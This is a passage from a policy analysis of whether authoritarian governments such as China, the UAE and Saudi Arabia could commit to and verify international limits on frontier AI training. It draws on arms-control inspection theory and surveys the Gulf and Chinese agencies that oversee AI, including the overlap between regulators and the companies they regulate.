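The legal scholar Angela Zhang describes this kind of power in *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage* (The Strategist, 2024). China and the UAE direct AI development from the top, invest through state companies and funds, and give companies access to valuable data. The Chinese government is a supplier, customer and investor as well as a policymaker. In the UAE, a state-funded institute built the Falcon language models. Zhang explains how these governments promote AI, but they could use the same connections to enforce a limit on it.

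Zhang's evidence also shows why autocracies might not bind themselves. Both countries have laws on privacy or intellectual property, but enforcement is lax because AI development often takes priority. A limit on training would conflict with that priority. The government could enforce the limit, but it could also quietly tell a favoured company to ignore it.

An autocracy could also drop a limit on AI as quickly as it imposed it. China enforced its zero-COVID policy for nearly three years, then abandoned most of it within about a month from December 2022. American executive orders are just as easy to drop, though statutes are harder to repeal.

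Elites who can block a reversal can usually also delay the original decision, so the most reliable arrangement would be a collective leadership that decides slowly but controls a state that carries out decisions quickly. The form of the limit also matters, because a government can withdraw an order to a company in an afternoon, but rebuilding a dismantled data centre or recovering chips shipped abroad takes much longer and is easier to notice.

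### Three kinds of leadership

According to the institutional view, a collective party leadership should sign agreements carefully and comply with them about as reliably as a democracy. Several senior figures would have to accept a breach, and the agreement should survive a change of leader. This prediction is weakest for secret violations that the whole leadership supports.

A party under one dominant leader should sign agreements more readily and comply with them less. Foreign governments can watch for signs of such rule, such as repeated purges or a leader who personally controls promotions and the security services. China is hard to classify. Xi Jinping removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and began a third term as party leader in 2022, and Dolan's estimates show weaker constraints since 2016. But the party still controls careers throughout the state, and Perry notes that leaders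 who inherit a party are less likely to take full personal control than other autocrats, most of whom consolidate power within a decade. Weeks's data end in 1999, well before Xi took power, so a good record for one-party states in those years may not apply to China now.

A ruling family can hold a monarch to a promise if its members run important parts of the state and can act together. In 1964 senior Saudi princes deposed King Saud and gave the throne to his half-brother Faisal. This check is weaker today because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's rise involved removing rival princes from command of the security forces. Foreigners may also struggle to see what a royal family has promised. According to IFES, an organisation that supports elections, the Middle East's absolute monarchs make few formal treaties and cooperate in secret instead.

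Even a strong ruling family will enforce only the promises it wants kept. In the UAE, the president's brother controls G42, the company that a limit on frontier AI would most affect. The family might insist on keeping a bargain that brings in American chips, but it has much less reason to punish the president for letting G42 exceed a limit on training.

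## The case that verification matters more than the type of government

Supporters of verification think an agreement could work even if nobody inside a country would punish a leader for breaking it, as long as outsiders detect a breach and respond. For example, if the United States would cut off G42's supply of chips after inspectors caught the company exceeding a limit on training, the UAE's ruling family would have a reason to comply whether or not it was honest.

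Rivals have long made arms agreements on this basis. As Egel and Vaynman (2021) write in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, states often negotiate without trusting each other to comply, but they need to believe that the other side sees some benefit in the deal. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

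Vaynman argues that doubt about a rival's intentions can even help produce agreements. A government that is certain its rival will cheat won't sign one. A government that has become unsure, perhaps because the rival's domestic politics are changing, may take a chance on an agreement but insist on intrusive monitoring. In September 1987, three months before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their intermediate-range missiles, President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. If Vaynman is right, governments that firmly believe autocracies always cheat could fail to sign the agreements that would test that belief.

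### When cheating pays

Suppose inspectors detect a violation with probability p. A government that cheats gains G if inspectors miss the violation and loses L if they detect it, while a government that complies gains and loses nothing. A government expects to gain from cheating when (1 − p)G is greater than pL. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent rule from a game between an inspector and a state.

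With G = 10 and L = 30, the break-even value of p is 10/(10 + 30), or 0.25. Cheating brings an average gain of 2 if inspectors catch 20% of violations, and an average loss of 2 if they catch 30%. So inspections can deter cheating even if they miss most violations, as long as the penalty is large enough. The type of government doesn't appear in the rule, although it can affect G, L and p.

The penalty depends on what other countries do after they detect a violation. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains that if the injured countries merely restore the military balance that would have existed without the agreement, a cheater who is caught ends up no worse off. L is then close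 to zero, so even very good inspections do not deter cheating.

Roberts adds that countries are reluctant to punish violations that don't threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's cheating, as did East Asian governments in Iraq's. Allies have also questioned American evidence of violations, sometimes because arguing about the evidence was easier than imposing sanctions. An AI agreement could face the same problem if a training run exceeded the limit but caused no visible harm.

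False alarms weaken deterrence too. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest government 10% of the time, and it loses 20 from each accusation, then it loses 2 on average by complying. This makes cheating relatively more attractive and raises the break-even p from 0.25 to 0.30. Avenhaus also shows that an inspector who expects compliance may be tempted to stop inspecting to avoid false alarms, which would make cheating safe again. The inspector can prevent this by publicly committing to inspections in advance.

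### How inspections expose secrets

Although verification is useful, rivals rarely agree to it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to the transparency-security trade-off, which arises because access that reveals cheating can also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. For example, an inspector who looks for banned weapons at a military base may also learn how to attack it.

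In their model, one state may arm itself in secret, and the other may respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. The first state can open itself to monitoring or stay closed, which leaves its rival to rely on spies and satellites. Any deal needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

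If monitoring were perfect and revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Each side would learn at once if the other cheated and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. Neither would therefore risk anything by signing, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

The earlier example can show how the two requirements conflict. In this simplified version, unlike in Coe and Vaynman's model, the limit on monitoring comes from the inspected state's own losses rather than its rival's temptation to exploit them. Suppose the agreement is worth 6 to the inspected state, and the state loses 20p from exposure, which rises with the probability of detection, p, because better detection takes more intrusive inspections. The state will accept a p of up to 0.30. Deterrence requires at least 0.25, so a deal is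 possible between 0.25 and 0.30. If the state instead loses 30p, it will accept a p of only up to 0.20, and no deal is possible even if it never meant to cheat.

A deal is easier to reach when outsiders can collect some evidence without inspectors. If satellites alone gave a p of 0.15, inspectors would need to add only 0.10. Even at the higher rate, the loss from exposure would then be 3, which is less than the value of the agreement.

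Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Between the wars, governments limited large warships without any inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship during the years it took to build. Aircraft were harder to limit, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military models. Britain opposed the inspections that a wider agreement needed, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. Britain was a democracy, so refusing inspections is not in itself a sign of autocracy or cheating.

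This evidence relies largely on what officials said about the risks, and officials may exaggerate them to avoid a limit they dislike. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders became more willing to accept inspectors although the weapons had not changed.

### Which technologies states can control

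Some technologies are easier to inspect than others. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to build AI far more capable than humans, draws on a study by Vaynman and Volpe of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They examined how easily an observer can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

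Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, but that access also reveals more about a state's other activities when the technology has many uses. The study covers 29 cases, counting some technologies more than once because they changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
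| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Inspections are easier to accept when a technology is less integrated with the rest of a country's military and economy. The same nuclear plant can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so outsiders have to inspect it, but a visit reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Satellites, by contrast, now serve many military and commercial purposes. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and American officials thought a ban on anti-satellite weapons would need inspections that revealed too much.

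The study cannot completely isolate the effect of technology. Coe and Vaynman, for example, credit better satellite surveillance for the American-Soviet missile limits of 1972, which followed a failed attempt in 1964. But in the same years the missiles had also moved into silos and no longer looked like civilian space rockets, and Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on that change.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the kinds of technology that states have almost never managed to limit. Inspectors may be unable to tell a military AI system from a civilian one without examining its inner workings, which could reveal secrets about many other systems. Even a simpler check, such as counting the compute in a data centre, could expose the centre's security systems and the vulnerabilities of its hardware, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*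 (2025). Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate what others do with such technologies instead of who has them. But other states could then respond only after the damage, which would be too late if a model had already escaped human control.

This pessimism may be excessive for a limit on training. If the limit covers every large run, inspectors need to know how much compute a developer used, but not whether the purpose was military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar years, a ban on making any motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but would have deprived civilians of new vehicles. A limit on frontier AI would also sacrifice some civilian benefits, though it would still allow smaller models. Researchers have proposed many ways to check such limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) analyses more than 20, and *Mechanisms to Verify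 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers governments that might spend billions of dollars to evade the limits.

*The Manhattan Trap* offers another reply, that states would accept more exposure because an agreement on superhuman AI would be worth so much to them. In the numerical example, raising the agreement's value from 6 to 9 makes a deal possible even when the loss from exposure is 30p. But high stakes may also make cheating more tempting. If G also rises from 10 to 20, deterrence requires a p of 0.40, but the state accepts at most 0.30. The argument works only if the danger of a race grows faster than the gain from winning it secretly.

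### Why the type of government still matters

Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary states. In one, a free press reports on the economy and the armed forces, and civilian companies own the sites that inspectors would visit. In the other, the government controls the press and the military runs the sites. Inspectors in the second state might discover corruption, economic weakness or divisions in the army, all of which the government wants to hide from its own people and from foreigners.

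A closed state therefore has two disadvantages. Outsiders learn less about it from newspapers, companies and former employees, so p is lower without inspectors, and each inspection exposes more secrets. So an open government might be able to reach a deal when a closed one, equally tempted to cheat, could not.

Rulers may also fear for their own survival. Soviet leaders worried that openness would make their citizens doubt the system, according to Egel and Vaynman. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq even after suspending his weapons programmes, because the palaces and security offices they wanted to visit held secrets about his personal security. The United States took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

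The same concern could apply to data centres controlled by a ruler's relatives or security services. China would probably find foreign inspections harder to accept than the UAE would, because American companies will already be using the chips in Abu Dhabi and will know a lot about the site.

An independent inspectorate could reduce exposure by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to trust it to protect secrets and to report violations. That trust is difficult to build after Iraq, where American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams.

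Statistical evidence supports the case for verification, but it also suggests that the type of government matters. In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow studied members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. Members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons when a larger share of all members had accepted substantial inspections. More democratic members were also less likely to pursue them, even after controlling for inspections, wealth, rivalries and alliances.

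Kaplow measured inspections across the whole treaty rather than country by country, so the result can't show that inspectors restrained a particular government. Other changes in the same years, such as the end of the Cold War, may explain part of the result. The estimates are also fragile because only nine countries had a weapons programme while they were members.

Members also paid attention to each other's behaviour. Among those most at risk of seeking nuclear weapons, the probability of doing so was about 25 percentage points higher when members' compliance record was slightly worsening than when it was slightly improving. The effect appeared only when at least a quarter of members had accepted substantial inspections. Kaplow's explanation is that a clean record reassures nobody if inspectors had little chance of finding a violation.

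### Where the three views disagree

People disagree about whether an agency created by decree can restrain a company that the rulers favour. Sceptics expect the agency to give way. Others think some autocracies can bind themselves, and they expect the agency to succeed when a party or ruling family wants the rule enforced. Supporters of verification rely less on the agency because foreign inspectors could check the company's data centres, but the inspectors would still need accurate records from the agency.

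People also disagree about why governments join AI agreements. Sceptics suspect they want publicity or technology. Those who think some autocracies can bind themselves expect a collective leadership to sign only agreements it intends to keep. Supporters of verification think the motive matters less than whether the government accepts checks and would lose something valuable if it failed them.

Past compliance offers a way to compare these predictions. If autocracies have often broken their promises even under strong inspections, that favours the sceptics. If party-led governments have complied more often than personalist ones, that supports the second view. If governments have complied more often wherever inspectors had good access, that supports the third.

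Closed governments might not allow checks on AI at all. This matters more to the case for verification than to the other two cases, because a government that would comply under inspection might still refuse to let inspectors in.

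## Gulf monarchies: who oversees AI in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

A foreign inspector checking compliance with a limit on AI training in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would need help from a local agency that knows what each data centre is running and can order the operator to stop. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to have given any agency that role. The UAE divides AI policy among several federal and local bodies, while Saudi Arabia has put most of it under the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA). In both countries, a senior member of the ruling family chairs both an oversight body and the AI company that body would most need to restrain.

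### The UAE's many bodies

Federal law generally applies throughout the UAE, but each of the seven emirates also makes its own laws. Latham & Watkins' *AI in the UAE* (2025) describes a further layer of free zones, which have special rules to attract business. One of them, the Dubai International Financial Centre, offers a licence specifically for AI companies.

Omar Al Olama became the UAE's federal AI minister in 2017. Most federal documents on AI since then have been advisory. The AI Office's 2022 ethics guide is non-binding, and so is the government's June 2024 charter, whose 12 principles include safety, privacy and human oversight. Binding rules mostly cover particular uses of AI. In Dubai, for instance, operating an autonomous vehicle on the roads requires a licence from the transport authority, which can also inspect the vehicle. Latham & Watkins lists no comparable licence for training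 a large model. Bahrain's draft law would go further by requiring a licence to develop or sell any AI system, according to Al-Khalifa.

The planned five-gigawatt campus is in Abu Dhabi, so the local body that matters most is the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the UAE, created it in January 2024 by Law No. 3 of 2024 and appointed its members. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* describes the council's job as policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. A later statement, *UAE President issues a resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, adds regulation to that job. Neither statement mentions penalties, inspections, staff or a budget.

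The council helped create an investor in the industry it regulates. Seven weeks after it was formed, the council announced MGX, a technology investment company, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). MGX's founding partners were G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state investment funds.

At the federal level, the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data on 14 June 2026. Al Olama leads it, and it reports directly to the Cabinet. It absorbs three bodies:

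- the Artificial Intelligence Office
- the digital government section of the telecommunications regulator
- the Emirates Data Office

The new authority will regulate AI and promote it. Ata's *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* reports that it will develop legislation, manage government data platforms and try to increase the AI sector's contribution to the economy. *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that it will promote compliance across federal entities. Neither mentions testing advanced models or fining developers. The authority must also align federal and local policy, but this duty is weaker than a power to overrule Abu Dhabi's council, whose members answer to the federal president.

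### A data protection law without a regulator

The UAE issued a data protection law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45, in 2021. As of June 2026, the law was in force, but the government had not issued the implementing rules. Companies need those rules to know, for example, how to report a data leak or when they may send personal data abroad.

Morgan Lewis says enforcement was weak because the government had not clearly assigned anyone to supervise private companies. The Emirates Data Office never became fully operational, so for more than four years there was no working regulator to push for the missing rules or apply them. The new federal authority may issue and enforce those rules, but Morgan Lewis warns that it could initially prioritize AI and digital government over data protection.

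Two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, have done better. Each has its own data protection rules and a commissioner that has issued decisions and imposed sanctions. The zones mainly serve foreign banks and investors, which probably gave the rulers more reason to build regulators that work.

### The December 2026 decree-law

In December 2026, the UAE Cabinet issued a decree-law on how federal bodies use AI. Al Amir describes its main duties in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. Federal bodies must assess and classify the risks of an AI system before and during its use, and the amount of human oversight must match those risks. They must also tell people when AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences for them. AI may recommend, but not make, decisions that call for official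 discretion.

The decree-law also lets federal bodies use AI without first amending the laws that define their powers. The government plans to start offering an AI assistant called Mira in March 2027 to everyone who uses its services.

These duties bind federal bodies but not private developers, so they would not limit what G42 trains. Their effect also depends largely on general regulations that the Cabinet has not yet issued, and such rules can take a long time, as the data protection law shows.

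### Saudi Arabia's single authority

SDAIA, which the king founded by Royal Order A/471 in 2019, has a broader mandate than any of the Emirati bodies. Al-Khalifa explains that a cabinet resolution gives it primary jurisdiction over operations, research and innovation in data and AI, and all the powers it needs to achieve its objectives. SDAIA writes policies and standards and oversees how others carry them out. But it is also supposed to develop the AI industry, and its officials would be holding that industry back if they delayed a risky Saudi model to test it.

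Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs SDAIA, according to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA President* and the newspaper Okaz. Abdullah Alghamdi runs it as president. The crown prince is also prime minister and chairs the Cabinet, which defined SDAIA's mandate and can change it. The king can replace the heads of such authorities by decree. In August 2026 he replaced the head of the government procurement authority, according to The National's *Saudi King reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026).

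Security officials had a large role in SDAIA from the start. Ajel's *New Saudi Center for Artificial Intelligence and National Data Management* lists eight members of the first board. Four were the interior minister, the national security adviser and the heads of general intelligence and state security.

Unlike the Emirati bodies, SDAIA has a published record of punishing violations, though only under the data protection law. Saudi Arabia issued that law in 2021, the same year as the UAE's, and it allows fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million). In June 2026 SDAIA fined or warned several entities, according to Akhbaar 24's *سدايا تغرّم وتنذر جهات خالفت نظام حماية البيانات الشخصية*. Their violations included using personal data for direct marketing without consent and failing to report leaks within 72 hours. SDAIA's own committees decided these cases, according to Al Bilad's *سدايا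 تفرض غرامات على مخالفات حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2026).

This record shows that a Gulf authority can enforce a technical rule. It doesn't show whether SDAIA would punish a company close to the ruler, because both newspapers' summaries call the violators only "entities". Saudi Arabia is still well ahead of the UAE here. Al Watan's *سدايا تطرح تعديلات لائحة حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2026) reports that in October SDAIA sought public comment on changes to the rules implementing its data protection law, when the UAE had only recently created a body that might write its own rules. Both governments are monarchies, so regime type does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that Saudi Arabia had a working authority with a clear mandate.

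SDAIA has less legal power over AI itself. Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. SDAIA can audit organisations that adopt its 2023 ethics principles, but its guidelines on generative AI are non-binding. A draft law from April 2025 would let foreign entities store data in Saudi Arabia under their own countries' laws. That might attract tenants to Saudi data centres but leave SDAIA with less authority over them.

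A draft Responsible AI Policy would give SDAIA more to enforce. It would make SDAIA the official overseer of AI systems, sort those systems into four risk levels and create a public register of them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation*. SDAIA would also respond to incident reports. The consultancy Access Partnership adds that high-risk systems would face audits. Consultation on the draft closed on 3 May 2026 and SDAIA then began processing the responses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Responsible AI Policy*.

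### Frontier risks in the Saudi framework

SDAIA also published a National AI Risk Management Framework in April 2026. The law firm Gowling WLG says it covers all government and private organisations in Saudi Arabia, including those that build or use large language models. But it is not mandatory. Akhbaar 24's *سدايا تطلق الإطار الوطني لإدارة مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report on the framework's official launch in July, calls it a guidance reference.

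Its seven categories include some frontier risks. One covers deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and another covers systems that do things their makers did not intend, including when several systems interact. Loss of human control is listed next to excessive trust in AI, so it may refer more to people who stop checking a system's work than to a system that resists them. Gowling's summary of the categories does not mention biological weapons or models that copy themselves.

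To score a risk, an organisation rates its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two. The highest impact rating covers threats to public safety and large leaks of sensitive data. The table shows how the framework would rate a harm with that impact.

| Chance of the harm in a given year | Score | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 1 × 4 = 4 | Medium |
| 1–10% | 2 × 4 = 8 | High |
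| 10–50% | 3 × 4 = 12 | High |
| 50% or more | 4 × 4 = 16 | Catastrophic |

This method is better suited to assessing everyday uses of AI than rare disasters. A 0.5% annual chance of a threat to public safety gets the same score as a minor problem that is almost certain to happen. Both are rated "medium", as is every risk in the framework's worked example, in which government staff use a language model to draft memos and reports. If 100 systems with this rating each carried an independent 0.5% annual chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 39%.

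The framework sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. Organisations assess their own systems and decide whether to launch, restrict or stop them. The framework could help developers organise their safety work, but a careless developer could ignore it or choose low ratings.

Another Saudi agency, the National Cybersecurity Authority, covers part of the gap. In July 2026 it asked for comments on draft guidelines on AI cybersecurity (*NCA Launches Public Consultation on "AI Cybersecurity Guidelines"*, 2026). Protecting an AI system from hackers is useful, particularly if they might steal a powerful model, but it does not show whether the model itself is dangerous.

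### Who chairs the regulators and the companies

The same people hold senior posts in government bodies that oversee AI and in companies that build it or invest in it. The government posts below come from official statements and the Saudi press, and the company posts were widely reported in 2025.

| Person | Oversight post | Company post |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's AI council | Chairman of G42 and MGX |
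| Peng Xiao | Member of the council | Chief executive of G42 |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Member of the council | Head of Mubadala, a founding partner of MGX |
| Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | Chairman of SDAIA's board | Chairman of Humain and of the sovereign fund that owns it |

The three Emiratis have held their council posts since the council was created. The president reappointed all three in February 2025, according to Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025). In January 2024, Tahnoun also chaired two sovereign funds, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and ADQ, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024).

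The conflict of interest would become acute if a safety test went badly. For example, an engineer might find that a model G42 is about to release can help a novice make a pathogen. Delaying the release by six months would lose G42 customers and reduce the value of MGX's investments. The council would have to decide whether to order the delay, and G42's chairman leads the council while its chief executive is a member. Both would know exactly what the delay would cost, but much of the harm from a release could fall on people outside the company and the country. Neither of the council's founding statements mentions a rule requiring them to step aside.

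The problem could arise even if everyone involved meant well. Executives tend to believe in their own products, and junior officials may hesitate to report bad news to a chairman who is also the president's brother and national security adviser. The federal authority is less closely tied to G42, but Al Olama, a minister of state, would be in a weak position to overrule Tahnoun. In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA's staff would have to recommend action against Humain to a board whose chairman also chairs Humain.

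### What the rulers want from AI

Both governments want income that does not depend on oil. The UAE's strategy aims for 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) of additional growth by 2031. In *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, Toukan (2025) puts the Gulf states' sovereign wealth at more than $5 trillion. Toukan writes that their AI strategies recognise social and ethical concerns but give more weight to the economy. An agency that serves such a strategy has reason to prevent accidents that would scare off investors, but also to avoid costly delays.

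American chips matter for the same plans. Gulf governments have to convince the United States that they will protect the chips, but Toukan expects it to put little pressure on them to develop AI responsibly. If so, these governments have a stronger incentive to record where chips are than to test what models can do. Those records would still help an inspector check compliance with a limit on compute.

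Prestige is another motive. The UAE often advertises that it was the first to appoint an AI minister, and the Saudi Cabinet named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence. A new authority or ethics charter brings good publicity when it is announced, whether or not anyone enforces it later. Toukan worries that non-binding rules could turn into what critics call ethics-washing, where a government or company adopts principles mainly to improve its image.

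AI can also help a government watch its critics. Toukan points to the Gulf states' record of using technology for surveillance and for repression abroad. The security chiefs on SDAIA's first board may have wanted to protect state data from foreign spies, which is legitimate, but their seats also gave people responsible for surveillance a say in the rules on personal data. An agency like this might be good at detecting misuse of AI by outsiders but unwilling to investigate misuse by the state.

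AlSaud's dissertation, *A Comparative Analysis of AI Governance* (2025), compares 22 British and 16 Emirati policy texts from 2017 to 2025 to try to measure how these priorities affect official policy. About 48% of the coded British material dealt with ethics, accountability or openness, and it included specific tools such as audit powers and ways to seek redress. The Emirati texts gave more weight to central direction, state use of AI and public security, and made officials accountable mainly to their superiors. AlSaud concludes that the type of government is the main reason for the difference. That is plausible, but the two countries also differ in many other ways, and policy texts show what governments write more than what they do.

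### Can one chain of command act faster?

Defenders of concentrated power could answer that the overlap between regulators and companies makes safety easier to impose. If Tahnoun decided that a G42 model was dangerous, he could stop it the same day, without a court delaying the order or lobbyists persuading a legislature to weaken it. He would also probably learn of the danger sooner than an outside regulator. Merging agencies has a similar advantage, and Morgan Lewis welcomes the new federal authority because it should end confusion about who is responsible for what.

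Experience supports part of this argument. The rulers were willing to restrict G42 when they promised to cut AI ties with China, but they got access to American chips in return. A safety limit might bring no such reward, and it could make the company lose its lead over competitors.

The UAE's record also suggests that a single chain of command is fast only when its leaders care about the task. Abu Dhabi's council announced MGX within seven weeks, while the federal government left its data protection law without implementing rules for more than four years, even though it had no elected opposition to delay them.

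A quick order also helps only if someone has tested the model, understood the results well enough to recognize the danger, and reported it to a person with the power to act. Having the same people hold several posts speeds up the reporting but doesn't improve the testing or the understanding, and it may discourage honest reporting. The UAE has already separated oversight from operation in nuclear power, where the regulator is a different body from the company that runs the reactors.

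### How the agencies compare

| | Abu Dhabi's AI council | UAE Federal Authority | SDAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founding act** | Law No. 3 of 2024 | Announced on 14 June 2026 | Royal Order A/471 of 2019 |
| **Head** | Sheikh Tahnoun | Omar Al Olama | The crown prince (board), Abdullah Alghamdi (president) |
| **Answers to** | Ruler of Abu Dhabi | Federal Cabinet | Prime minister, who is also its chairman |
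| **Main work** | Policy, investment, regulation | Policy, data, digital government | Promotion, standards, data protection |
| **Penalties** | None announced | None announced | Fines and warnings under the data protection law |
| **Known enforcement** | None | None yet | Penalties in June 2026 |
| **Frontier AI** | No testing duty announced | No testing duty announced | Voluntary guidance without testing rules |

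SDAIA has the most capacity of the three. It has a clear mandate, runs an enforcement process and has begun to document the risks of advanced AI. It could probably make an ordinary Saudi company register a system or report an accident if the draft Responsible AI Policy took effect. The UAE's federal authority is too new to judge, and Abu Dhabi's council looks more like a body for directing investment than a regulator.

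None of these agencies yet looks able to oversee frontier AI on its own. Both governments could halt a training run if their leaders wanted to, but neither appears to require developers to submit advanced models for testing, and the officials closest to the problem work under people who profit from the companies. A foreign government could more reasonably rely on these agencies for records of chips and data centres than for a safety judgement against G42 or Humain. It would have more reason to trust them if Saudi Arabia made audits mandatory and applied them to Humain, or if the UAE gave a named regulator the power to inspect G42.

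## One-party states: who oversees AI in China and Vietnam

China has a regulator that can keep an AI product off the market, which neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to have. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and show that it passes required tests. The CAC designed the system mainly to keep forbidden political content out of chatbots' answers, and has only recently begun to pay attention to dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Vietnam passed a broad AI law in December 2025 and is still writing the rules to apply it.

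### Party commissions and ministries

In China, the Communist Party sets the direction of AI policy and the ministries write the rules. The Party works through commissions of senior leaders, each covering a field such as cyberspace, science or foreign affairs. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the commissions give political direction and approval but seldom deal with detailed requirements. Almost all of China's AI regulations come from the ministries and agencies below them. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the main development plans, such as the 2025 "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy.

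Some bodies belong to both the Party and the state. The CAC regulates the internet and also serves as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. Xi Jinping used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. His propaganda role helps explain what the CAC looks for in an AI model. But because the CAC is close to Cai, a warning about a dangerous model could also reach Xi quickly.

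| Body | Main work on AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding rules, registers and tests public AI services |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy, coordinates AI policy between ministries, leads the AI+ plan |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes AI in industry, supports technical standards, leads on ethics reviews |
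| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research, advises the leadership on where AI is heading |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in international talks |
| Ministry of Public Security | Investigates AI-enabled crime, enforces network security |
| Ministry of State Security | Gathers foreign intelligence, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities |

The NDRC gained its role after ChatGPT appeared. Chinese leaders had spent the previous years disciplining technology companies, and the gap with the United States alarmed them. They apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the government, but never announced this, so outsiders can't tell how the coordination works or whether it works well. Since mid-2023, the NDRC has been listed second on the most important AI regulations.

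China's foreign ministry is visible abroad but has little power over other agencies at home. Its arms control department coordinates the ministry's work on AI and can negotiate principles with other governments. But Asia Society writes that it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission or the security services. If the ministry promised to limit training runs, other agencies would have to enforce the limit.

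China's armed forces track AI separately from the civilian regulators. Small military teams in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an look for commercial breakthroughs with military uses and report them to their superiors. The regulators may therefore know little about the most sensitive uses of Chinese models.

Asia Society thinks this fragmentation is deliberate. Xi has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders, whose agencies check one another, so that no subordinate can control the whole field. This probably also means only Xi can settle a serious dispute between, for example, a regulator who wants to delay a model and a planner who wants it released.

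### How a chatbot gets approved

For a company in Hangzhou that wants to release a general-purpose chatbot, the main rules are the interim measures on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies issued in July 2023. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that they cover services for the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a general-purpose chatbot easily could, the provider must file it with the CAC and, where required, complete a security assessment before launch.

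The company first tests the model itself or hires an outside firm to do so. In 2024, TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, listed 31 risks to test for. Eight fall under violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the political system and damage to the national image, but also terrorism and obscenity. The rest cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

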